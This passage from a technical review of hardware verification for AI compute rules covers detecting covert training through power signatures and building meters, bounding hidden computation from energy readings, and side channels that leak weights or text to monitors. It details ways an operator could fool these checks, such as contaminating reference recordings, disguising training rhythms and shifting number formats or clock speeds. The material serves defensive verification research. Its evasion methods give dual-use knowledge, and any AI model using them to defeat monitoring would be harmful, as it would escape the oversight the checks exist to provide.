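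The experiment used one model with 168 million parameters and left out the disguise that had been hardest to detect in the earlier studies. The margin was also thin, with a threshold of 0.629 and a lowest score of 0.658 for the hidden run most like declared work. A real service with many models and changing demand would need far more reference recordings, and Kimpson did not test whether the margin would remain under those conditions.

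### When the reference recordings are wrong

The reference consists of two sets of recordings. The check uses the learning set to characterize declared work and the threshold set to determine how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. Kimpson placed the threshold at the score that 95% of the threshold set fell below.

The check can fail loudly, with alarms on declared work that alert the verifier to a problem, or silently, letting hidden training through without warning. Kimpson produced both kinds of failure by changing the reference, and used a sample of known training as a positive control to test whether the check still worked.

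| Fault in the reference | Alarms on declared work | Hidden training | Does a known training sample expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work missing from both sets | On for 99.97% of idle time | Flagged | Not needed, because the failure is loud |
| Declared work in the threshold set but not the learning set | None | All 188 episodes missed | Yes: the check flags only 0.17% of the sample |
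| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Fewer than before | The run most like declared work missed entirely | No: the check still flags over 99.6% of the sample |
| Training makes up 7% of the learning set | Fewer than before | Full fine-tuning missed, but a lighter method caught | Only if the sample is full fine-tuning |

The result in the second row can happen without cheating if inspectors leave idle time out of the learning set but include it in the threshold set. Idle time then looks very unusual, so the threshold rises until idle time passes, which lets training pass too.

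An operator could cause the last two faults by training while the inspectors record. The threshold depends on the top 5% of scores, so a small amount of training can raise it. Ordinary training still scores high enough to trigger the alarm, so it is a misleading test. A useful positive control has to resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

Verifiers therefore need to witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them. They should also record on several days. In a small test by Kimpson, a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% within that session.

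Baker and colleagues suggest recording the reference on the verifier's own chips. This would keep the operator's hidden work out of the reference, but signatures from the verifier's chips would have to match those from the operator's. Kimpson couldn't test this with a single H200. Kimpson compares the problem of trusting the reference to warhead verification, where inspectors who check weapons against a template must first establish that the template is genuine.

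### Tracking a drifting rhythm at the building's meter

One meter on the building's supply would be much easier to install and guard than a probe on each of 100,000 chips, but it can't show the details that the probes record. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that power supplies smooth out fast changes, so the building's total draw takes at least about 50 milliseconds to change. The shared rhythm of training is slow enough for the meter to detect. It may also be clearer there than on one card, since a chip training alone doesn't pause to synchronize with others. Kimpson and colleagues found that on one A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

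A simple way to find the rhythm would be to look for a peak at one frequency. This fails because the rhythm drifts. One overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours, and the peak spreads over many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues follow the rhythm with the Viterbi algorithm, a method that researchers also use in sonar and gravitational-wave searches:

1. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
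2. For each frame, they measure the strength of the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. They compare each strength with the median for that frame and take the logarithm. The result, $L$, is 0 for a typical frequency and 1 for one about 2.7 times as strong.
4. They choose one frequency in every frame so that the path has the highest possible score.

The score is

$$V = \frac{1}{36}\left[\sum_{j} L_j - \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right],$$

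where $L_j$ is the value of $L$ at the chosen frequency in frame $j$, and $k_j$ is the number of that frequency, from 1 to 23. The second sum subtracts one point for every step up or down. If a rhythm drifts from 0.9 to 1.15 Hz, the path moves four steps and its score falls by only 4/36, or 0.11. Random noise may be strong at 0.5 Hz in one frame and at 1.5 Hz in the next, so following it costs too much. The algorithm finds the best path without trying them all, because at each frame it keeps only the best path to each frequency.

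Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute windows without the large training run caused a false alarm. At that threshold, the method detected every undisguised run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

These results apply to a training run that takes up 90% of the building's AI load. They provide little evidence about whether a verifier could detect a few thousand chips training in secret while the rest of a 100,000-chip building serves customers. Kimpson and colleagues tested training runs that took up as little as 20% of the load, but they filled the remainder with other training rather than inference. To detect a small hidden run, a verifier would probably need separate meters on smaller groups of racks.

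### Why two readings per second are enough

A meter that takes two readings per second can directly represent rhythms up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm shows up in the readings at a lower frequency, so a 1.3 Hz cycle looks like a 0.7 Hz one. The tracker still detects the run because it needs only a steady rhythm somewhere in its range. At one reading per second, a 0.9 Hz cycle would appear at 0.1 Hz, outside that range, and the detection rate falls to 33%.

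The meter must also average power over a short enough period. If each reading covers a full second, a 1 Hz cycle almost disappears, because every reading includes one high phase and one low phase. Averaging over half a second preserves about 64% of the swing, which is enough to detect the cycle.

Many meters filter out fast signals before sampling so that they don't appear at false frequencies. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole range. The filter also helps because not every fast signal comes from training. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes a 14.7 Hz oscillation that lasted about two hours and came from a part of Virginia utility Dominion's grid with many data centres. At two readings per second without a filter, it would look like a 0.7 Hz training rhythm. Averaging the power over each half-second would weaken it by about 96%,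 so a slow meter should do some averaging before recording each reading.

### What disguises cost

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises at a total of 46 strengths. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of them. Random pauses hid at most 24% of windows and made training take 2.6 times as long.

The most effective disguise varied the amount of work between model updates. It keeps the chips busy, so it costs no processing speed, but it makes the training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues explain this with a formula for the progress from one update on a batch of $B$ examples:

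$$h(B) = \frac{B}{B + B_{\text{noise}}}$$

$B_{\text{noise}}$ is the batch size at which an update makes half as much progress as it could with unlimited examples. Doubling a batch less than doubles the progress, so a mixture of very large and very small batches makes less progress than equal batches with the same total number of examples.

In a test that trained a 30-million-parameter model on 400 million tokens, one form of the disguise hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more compute to reach the same quality. Another hid up to 73% and needed 93% more, or 81% after careful tuning, so the form that hid more windows also needed less extra compute. Nobody has measured the extra compute needed for a large model. The formula implies that it would be lower if the operator's normal batches were small compared with $B_{\text{noise}}$.

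### From five-minute windows to a whole day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about three of them would trigger an alarm even if the operator were honest, so a single alarm proves little. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work, and call the fraction that scored at least as high $p$. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did for messages hidden in answers, they start from 1 and multiply the running total by

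$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

after each window, and raise an alarm when it passes 1,000. A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while a perfectly average one multiplies it by about 0.7. A disguise can therefore hide most windows and still fail, because the remaining windows are unusual too often. Under the disguise that hid up to 73% of windows, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run caused a false alarm.

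Over the day, 13% of runs went undetected. Almost none would have if each window had an independent 27% chance of detection, but the windows of one run share the same basic rhythm and background load. The 27% is an average over very different runs. Those with a rhythm between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz triggered an alarm in only 1% to 7% of windows, close to the rate for honest runs. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so this test would probably never catch them.

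Dependence between windows can also cause false alarms, because the test's stated false-alarm rate assumes that honest windows are independent. In a real building, a harmless machine could produce a similar rhythm for weeks, and the test would keep counting it as new evidence. The verifier would have to calibrate the test on long recordings from that building.

### Rhythms with other causes

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five kinds of work that have a rhythm similar to training but train no model, including an ordinary program that runs in a loop and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three classifiers that combined several features of the signal each labelled at least 97% of every kind as training. A better classifier would not solve this, because no power meter can distinguish two workloads with identical power draw.

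Honest inference could cause the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues had no measured inference data, so they assumed it has no steady rhythm, but recordings by Wang and colleagues show that it sometimes does. If a token takes 30 milliseconds and all requests start together, answers of about 20 to 110 tokens would produce a rhythm in the tracker's range. This matters less in a large building because the rhythms of many independent servers partly cancel. The combined swing of 10,000 such servers would be about 100 times that of one server, whereas 10,000 synchronised chips swing 10,000 times as much as one chip.

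Training can also run without regular synchronisation, a case Kimpson and colleagues did not consider. Under DiLoCo, for example, groups of chips train separately between exchanges, so their power cycles could drift out of step and partly cancel at the building's meter.

Operators also have legitimate reasons to smooth their power draw. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, the American utility Southern Company limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Based on the simulation's figures, the power draw of a training run on 100,000 chips would swing by about 25 megawatts. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists the usual remedies: software that adjusts the work, chip settings that limit sudden changes in power, and batteries or capacitors in the racks.

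Enough energy storage could completely flatten the load at the building's meter without slowing training. The verifier could then place its meter between the storage and the chips, as with storage installed to block leaks. Kimpson and colleagues add that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, either meter has to be inside them too.

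## Calculating how much hidden computation a power meter cannot exclude

Even if a power meter detects no training rhythm, the verifier doesn't know how much the chips computed. Hidden inference may have no steady rhythm, and many proposed rules limit the number of operations regardless of their pattern. To count operations, the verifier can use total energy instead of the shape of the power signal, since every operation uses energy.

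In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate a hidden-compute bound, β. This is the most undeclared computation that an energy reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same time. If β is 0.2 for one day, a verifier cannot tell from the reading whether the operator hid nothing or as much as a fifth of the machine's daily capacity.

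### Why one reading fits many workloads

A chip's power draw is approximately

$$P = rF + P_0,$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation and $P_0$ is the overhead, meaning the power that flows even when the chip computes nothing. The meter shows only $P$. Many cheap operations can therefore produce the same reading as fewer expensive ones.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much $r$ varies by having an Nvidia A100 multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations, whatever the matrices contain. Across 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25.

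**Number format** matters most. Energy per operation typically differed by a factor of 13.5 between 32-bit and 8-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers switch fewer circuits, and the chip can do more of them at once. *FPnew* (2020) also found that a multiply-add on a research chip took 65% less energy with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, and that each further halving of the length cut the energy roughly in half.

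**Data values** changed the energy by a factor of 1.88. A circuit uses energy when a bit flips, so multiplying numbers with alternating bit patterns takes much more energy than multiplying zeros. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier A100 test in which random values drew 67% more power than fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so each operation used about 1.74 times as much energy. According to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), the values themselves matter less than how much they change from one row or column to the next.

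**Memory use** made only a 4% difference on the A100, because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. The effect can be larger. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large multiplication on Nvidia's newer B200. Rewriting the software to move less data cut the multiplication's total energy use by 5.5%.

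**Voltage** matters because energy per operation rises with its square, and a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed. The clock has no other direct effect on $r$, because doubling it at constant voltage doubles both the operations and the power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham weren't allowed to control the clock on their machine, so they assumed a factor of 1.5, based on a voltage range of about 10% either way. Slowing the clock doesn't always save energy overall, because a slower job draws overhead power for longer. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports U-shaped curves of energy against clock speed for inference on an A100.

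The operator controls all four, and an outside power meter measures none of them.

### Deriving the bound

The calculation covers a period of length $T$ and uses these quantities:

- $C_{\text{dec}}$ and $C_{\text{cov}}$ are the numbers of declared and hidden (covert) operations.
- $r_{\text{lo}}$ and $r_{\text{hi}}$ are the lowest and highest energy that a declared operation could cost.
- $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could add.
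- $\Delta E_0$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy.
- $C_{\text{max}}$ is the number of operations the machine could do in the period at its published peak speed for the declared number format.
- $h = C_{\text{dec}}/C_{\text{max}}$ is the fraction of that capacity used by declared work.
- $\gamma$ is the peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by the peak speed in the declared format.

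1. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain. The highest such total is $r_{\text{hi}}C_{\text{dec}}$ plus the highest possible overhead.
2. A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at $r_{\text{lo}}$ per operation, and keeps the overhead as low as possible. This frees $(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0$ joules.
3. It spends those joules on hidden operations at $r_{\text{cov}}$ each. Dividing the freed energy by $r_{\text{cov}}$ gives the largest possible $C_{\text{cov}}$, and dividing by $C_{\text{max}}$ turns this into a fraction of the machine:

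$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + b, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}C_{\text{max}}}.$$

4. The hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes at least $hT$, which leaves at most $(1-h)T$, so the capacity limit is $\gamma(1-h)$.
5. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller one:

$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + b,\;\; \gamma(1-h)\right].$$

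More declared work gives the operator more energy to hide behind but less time to use it. The worst case is where the two limits are equal. If $s$ stands for $(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})/r_{\text{cov}}$, this happens at

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \frac{\gamma(s+b)}{s+\gamma}.$$

With the invented values $s = 1.5$, $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the worst case is $\beta = 2 \times 1.6/3.5 \approx 0.91$, which occurs at $h = 1.9/3.5 \approx 0.54$. If the declared work uses 20% of the machine, the energy limit applies and β is $0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.4$. If it uses 90%, the capacity limit applies and β is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

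The capacity limit doesn't depend on the meter. A verifier that could confirm that declared work used 90% of peak capacity could calculate the value of 0.2 without a power reading. But $h$ compares the work with the chip's peak speed, and a chip can be busy all day while doing much less arithmetic than its peak allows.

### What the A100 measurements give

The main result assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work, here 16-bit floating point. The energy per declared operation then lies between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ. Without that check, an operator could declare 32-bit work and run it with 8-bit numbers, which could free as much as 18.7 pJ per declared operation, enough for more than 36 hidden operations.

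To estimate the overhead, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the chip's power draw in five idle states, from cold to just after heavy work. Allowing for meter error, the overhead ranged from 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts.

The energy used by a hidden operation was measured by adding increasing numbers of 8-bit multiplications of zeros to a fixed 10-second schedule. Each extra operation added 0.53 pJ, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. Dividing the chip's total energy by its number of operations would have given a figure 0.26 pJ higher, because the total includes overhead that the chip draws even without hidden work. The resulting bound on hidden computation would have been too low.

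The A100's published peaks are 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so $\gamma = 2$. The other two inputs are

$$s = \frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2\text{ W}}{0.51\text{ pJ} \times 312\times10^{12}\text{ per second}} \approx 0.26,$$

which gives $\beta^* \approx 1.16$ at $h \approx 0.42$.

The value exceeds 1 because the hidden work runs twice as many operations per second as the 16-bit work that defines the machine's capacity. The hidden work takes up 58% of the period, so the value is $2 \times 0.58 = 1.16$. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the worst case falls to 0.66. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider this a reasonable restriction for secret training of a frontier model, for which they do not think 8-bit integers are a viable format.

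### How much a tested schedule hid

The upper bound of 1.16 assumes that declared work uses the least energy per unit of work, that overhead is at its lowest, and that hidden work also uses the least energy per unit. Perhaps no real schedule can achieve all three at once, so the amount an operator can actually hide may be smaller.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore built a schedule that hides extra computation. In the honest version, an A100 ran a fixed number of 16-bit multiplications on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle until 10 seconds had passed. In the cheating version, it ran the same number on data that takes less energy and filled part of the idle time with 8-bit operations. The test accepted a cheating run if its energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations.

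Accepted runs hid 0.19 of the machine's capacity when declared work used 10% of it, and 0.41 when declared work used 21.6%, where the formula allows 0.72. The largest success was narrow, since the repeat with the highest meter reading was below the limit by only 0.86% of the honest average. With more than about 24% declared work, the chip did not have time for enough hidden operations, because real software runs below the published peak speeds. Using measured speeds instead of published ones lowers the theoretical worst case from 1.16 to 0.91.

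The true worst case under these conditions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 on the tested hardware. However, the hidden operations in the 0.41 schedule use 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. Useful work takes more energy. In a separate test, the 8-bit layer of a real language model that used the least energy still needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At that rate, the same energy would support hidden work equal to only about 0.09 of the machine, rather than 0.41.

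### What further conditions achieve

The next table shows how the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more about the hidden work. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Effect on the formula | Worst-case β | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work used 16-bit numbers | $r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}$ is 1.09 pJ | 1.16 | A trusted meter and a check of the format |
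| Clock and memory use are known | $r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}$ shrinks | Not calculated | Trusted readings, locked clocks or an outside sensor |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work | $r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}$ falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | The original software, model and inputs, and closely matching chips |
| Hidden work resembles the tested model layers | $r_{\text{cov}}$ rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | Grounds for ruling out cheaper work |
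| The chip was never cold or empty | Overhead width falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | Evidence that a model stayed loaded throughout |

Re-running the declared work greatly reduces the amount of hidden computation that a power meter cannot exclude, because the verifier can measure how much energy that work uses with its actual data. The operator can then no longer claim that the data required more energy than it did. Here the verifier uses replay to compare energy use rather than to check outputs.

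The remaining 0.05 pJ is an assumed allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's, although three more A100s gave energy figures within 2% to 3% of the first chip's. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, as it might be for chips from another manufacturer, β would be about 0.54.

A re-run also has to match the operator's clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know that speed, the operator can claim that the chip ran at a higher voltage, and β stays at about 1. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready for use: signed readings from the chip, a rule that fixes the speed, or an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions.

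Even a correct clock reading may not be enough. Liu and colleagues found that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 switches between two voltage curves depending on its temperature. The B200 runs 13% to 21% faster for the first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work, before its power limit slows it down. A verifier would therefore need continuous clock readings, and probably the temperature too.

More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues found that a model including voltage and the path of each data transfer estimated the B200's energy use with an average error of 0.69%. Estimates that used one fixed energy per operation were wrong by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. The model needs detailed counts of operations and memory traffic, which a verifier could collect on its own chips during the re-run. Such a model might adjust the measured energy for the operator's clock speed, although nobody has tested it against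 a cheating operator.

The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 is less well supported, because the verifier cannot determine from any measurement what the hidden work was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. The configurations consumed 2.54 and 3.21 pJ per operation, partly because some of each layer still used 16-bit numbers. The researchers do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy. Since data values changed the energy per operation by a factor of only about 1.9, plain 8-bit multiplication of real data might take closer to 1 pJ. At 1 pJ, β after a re-run would be about 0.18.

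Ruling out a cold chip gives the last reduction, lowering the bound to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70% of that. A trusted device that measured the overhead directly could lower the bound to 0.030.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes a perfect meter. Random noise averages out over a long period, but a constant calibration error doesn't. Assuming the lowest energy use per unit of hidden computation, every 8 watts of uncertainty per A100 adds about 0.05 to the overhead term. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used the chip's own energy counter, whose accuracy Nvidia doesn't specify, and allowed for an error of 5%. A verifier's meter on the power feed would also include the power used for cooling and lost in the power supply, and both would widen the overhead range.

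The meter also has to record steady power. The probe that Kimpson used for signature checks can't do this because it responds only to changes in current and misses the power that the chip draws through its circuit-board slot. Short tests also introduce error. In *FinGraV* (2024), the error was about 80% for a multiplication much shorter than the sensor's one-millisecond averaging time and about 20% for a longer one. A verifier that re-runs short tasks should therefore repeat them for a second or more.

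The assumption that the declared work really ran matters more. Suppose an operator declares work worth 80% of an A100's capacity. With $\gamma = 2$, the capacity limit is 0.4. If the operator never ran that work, the whole machine was free and the limit is 2. Replay can confirm that the recorded outputs are correct, but the operator might have computed them earlier or in another building. Cryptographic proofs may not show that the declared work ran either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite an attack in which a "hollow" model that needs almost no real computation passes a proof of inference.

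The energy ranges are also incomplete because the clock stayed within 3% of one speed during the main measurements. The figure of 1.16 therefore excludes what an operator could gain by changing the clock speed. If a lower voltage cut the energy of both declared and hidden operations by a third, the formula would give about 1.5. This is probably too high, since a slower chip also has less capacity, but 1.16 is still not a safe upper limit when the operator controls the clock.

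The declared work in the tests also differed from much of what a commercial data centre does. Large matrix multiplications reuse their data heavily, whereas the speed of generating tokens depends mostly on how fast the chip can read memory. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect memory use to matter much more for token generation. A verifier would have to measure the energy range for that work before applying the bound to a data centre that serves customers.

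Results from one type of chip do not carry over to another. *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (2020) compared four older generations of chips. By one of its two methods, an integer addition used about 15 times as much energy on a Maxwell chip as on the later Volta, and more than four times as much on Turing, which came after Volta, as on Volta.

The best number format for hidden work can also vary by chip. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's B300 of 2,250 trillion operations per second with 16-bit floating-point numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit floating-point numbers and only 150 trillion with 8-bit integers. Hidden work in 8-bit integers, which was fast and used little energy on the A100, would run at one-fifteenth the speed of declared 16-bit work on the B300. An operator would probably use 8-bit floating point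 instead, which keeps $\gamma$ at 2, but the A100 tests didn't measure that format's energy use. If the operator can train in 8-bit floating point, hidden work is also no longer restricted to 16-bit formats.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not give a bound for a whole building, where the operator can also choose how to divide declared work among chips and formats. If the single-chip results applied to 100,000 A100s, a fraction of 0.059 would equal the full 16-bit capacity of 5,900 chips. The lowest bound they give for hidden 16-bit training is 0.23, after a re-run at a known clock speed. At the published peak speed, 23% of the building's chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 16 days.

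## Keeping the operator's secrets from the monitor

Each condition that lowers the hidden-compute bound requires the verifier to learn more about the operator's work, such as the number format, the clock speed, or the actual software and inputs. The same access could expose the model's design, its weights or customers' text, so the operator may insist on revealing less.

Arms-control negotiators faced the same conflict in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also use the visits to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security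 magazine, a similar problem is likely to arise with data centres, because evidence of compliance could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

### What a sensor near the chip can recover

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) shows that a cheap sensor can reveal a neural network's structure by measuring the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe for recognising training measures the same kind of field in the same place.

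Later studies tried to recover weights and text. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered weights from two Nvidia chips. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered words as a language model generated them. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a software attack that needs no sensor, because the attacker runs a program on the same chip.

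| Study | Hardware | Position or access | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and Xiao | Graphics card | $3 magnetic sensor at the power cable | Layer structure and settings |
| Horvath and colleagues, close range | Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer | Probe at the exposed chip | All 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network |
| Horvath and colleagues, long range | RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card | Antenna 100 cm away, behind glass | Three weights, whose true values ranked 1st, 5th and 12th among 5,106 candidates |
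| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, a hobby computer | Probe on the underside of the circuit board | 97.2% of words from a list of 50 |
| *PAGE404* | GH200, a data-centre chip | Program in another partition of the chip | Which language model was running, and the lengths of its inputs and outputs |

Of the devices attacked, only the GH200 is a data-centre chip, and the attack on it revealed the model's identity and the length of its text. The attacks on weights and words used smaller devices under favourable conditions. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed, made the model give two-token replies, and trained their software on about 84,500 labelled recordings. For words outside the training list, the software ranked the correct word in the top 100 of 128,000 candidates in 67% of cases.

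In the close-range test, Horvath and colleagues chose inputs so that only one unknown weight affected each measurement. They say this would not work on language models, because these turn each token into a fixed list of numbers before the main computation starts. For the long-range test, they assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, and they needed 2 million recordings. They describe this attack as not yet practical and say metal shielding would stop it.

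An operator still can't dismiss these results, because a verifier has advantages that a thief lacks. It could keep a sensor beside the chips for years, practise on identical chips of its own, and query the model as an ordinary customer. The methods are also improving. Horvath and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings to recover weights at close range, compared with millions for *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack on a similar device. If an operator has customised an open model with LoRA, an attacker needs to recover only the small set of weights that changed.

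Simpler facts leak much more easily. The antenna recordings of the RTX 4090 clearly showed how many tokens it generated. According to *Energon* (2025), programs without special privileges can read the power and temperature of Nvidia chips, even on virtual machines, and these readings reveal details of the language model.

### Recovering text from expert selections

Mixture-of-experts models are a particular concern because their routing depends on the text. In each layer, a router selects a few small subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tests whether these selections are enough to reconstruct what a user wrote.

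Their model, gpt-oss-20b, selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the selections for one token carry at most

$$24 \times \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits}.$$

The model uses some combinations more than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. The selections could easily contain enough information to identify a token, since that takes only about 18 bits with the model's vocabulary of 201,088.

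A decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1% of the tokens. A second decoder, trained on 100 million tokens of text with known selections, used the selections for 32 consecutive tokens together and recovered 91.2%. Random errors in the selections lowered the second decoder's accuracy but didn't prevent recovery.

Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoders the expert selections from all 24 layers, whereas anyone using a real sensor would have to infer them first. They cite earlier research that inferred selections from a chip's performance counters. They also point out that data centres may place experts on different chips, so that knowing which chip is active reveals the expert.

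This gives operators a reason to resist separate power meters on every chip, or taps that show which links inside the building are busy. However, commercial servers process many requests at once, and a meter would record the combined power draw of the experts used for all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a decoder could separate the requests.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

A device on the outside links can collect information about conversations without decrypting them. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece.

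In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 commercial models, training classifiers to find questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations and penalises false alarms.

They project that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations on 17 models without a false alarm. They had too little data to support this projection, because they used at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even if none of those questions caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be one in 4,000, which would mean more than two false alarms for every conversation about money laundering.

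Adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. *NetEcho* (2025) explains how an eavesdropper can estimate how many tokens each packet contains when a service groups tokens together. Some providers have added countermeasures since McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem to them.

For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models, which they ran on a server with two H100 chips. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. From the answers alone, it identified which of six kinds of task the user had set with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They had trained the classifier on labelled examples of every model and kind of task, which makes the test easier than real surveillance.

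The secure gateway's re-timing would hide much of this from outsiders if the gateway also made all packets the same size. The most useful clue in the experiment was the pattern of packet bursts, which a fixed schedule removes. An observer could still see the length of an answer, but total volume alone identified the model only 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The hashes sent to the verifier need the same protection, because one hash per packet would reveal the number and timing of the packets.

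Re-timing also removes evidence that a verifier might want. Pouryousef and colleagues could tell apart two models built from the same base model, so traffic patterns might reveal that an operator had replaced an approved model with a retrained version. The verifier loses little without this evidence, since replay checks the model more directly.

### Ways to reveal less

War on the Rocks argues that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what a device collected, kept and disclosed instead of relying on a promise to ignore secrets. The proposals below meet this requirement in different ways.

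| Measure | What the verifier loses | What the operator must trust | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower sampling | Some accuracy and very brief events | That the sensor can't record faster than agreed | Its own sensor and the place where it is attached |
| Sealed unit that releases only a verdict | The signal behind the verdict | That the unit has no hidden memory or transmitter | That the unit runs the agreed test on the real signal |
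| Hashes only, with the operator watching the link | All content until a replay | Its own check of the hashes, and the replay facility | Its own hash processor, and inspection of the cables |
| Trusted execution environment | Everything the approved software does not report | The chipmaker, and anyone with physical access | The chipmaker's design and signing keys |

Sampling more slowly is the protection that interferes least with verification. Alhalawani and colleagues took 500 million readings per second, about 13,000 times the rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still recognised training well. Reading less often should therefore protect weights and individual words.

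It protects a model's structure less well. If a model with 80 layers takes 30 milliseconds to produce a token, each layer takes about 0.4 milliseconds. A probe with 38,000 readings per second would take about 14 readings per layer, which might be enough to count the layers. A building meter with 20 readings per second could not separate the tokens, let alone the layers. To ensure the verifier's sensor stays slow, the two sides could put a simple electrical filter in front of it. The filter would have no software and few enough parts for both sides to inspect.

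Reporting only hashes hides the content, but the record of activity can still reveal a lot. The article in War on the Rocks warns that even summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until better analysis tools exist. The operator could hide changes in demand by reporting a fixed number of hashes per hour, including dummy ones.

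To replay a sample of the work, a facility needs the model and the customers' text, so the operator has to trust the facility's walls, guards and machines. The hashes protect the traffic that the verifier doesn't select for replay, which is nearly all of it.

### A sensor that releases only a verdict

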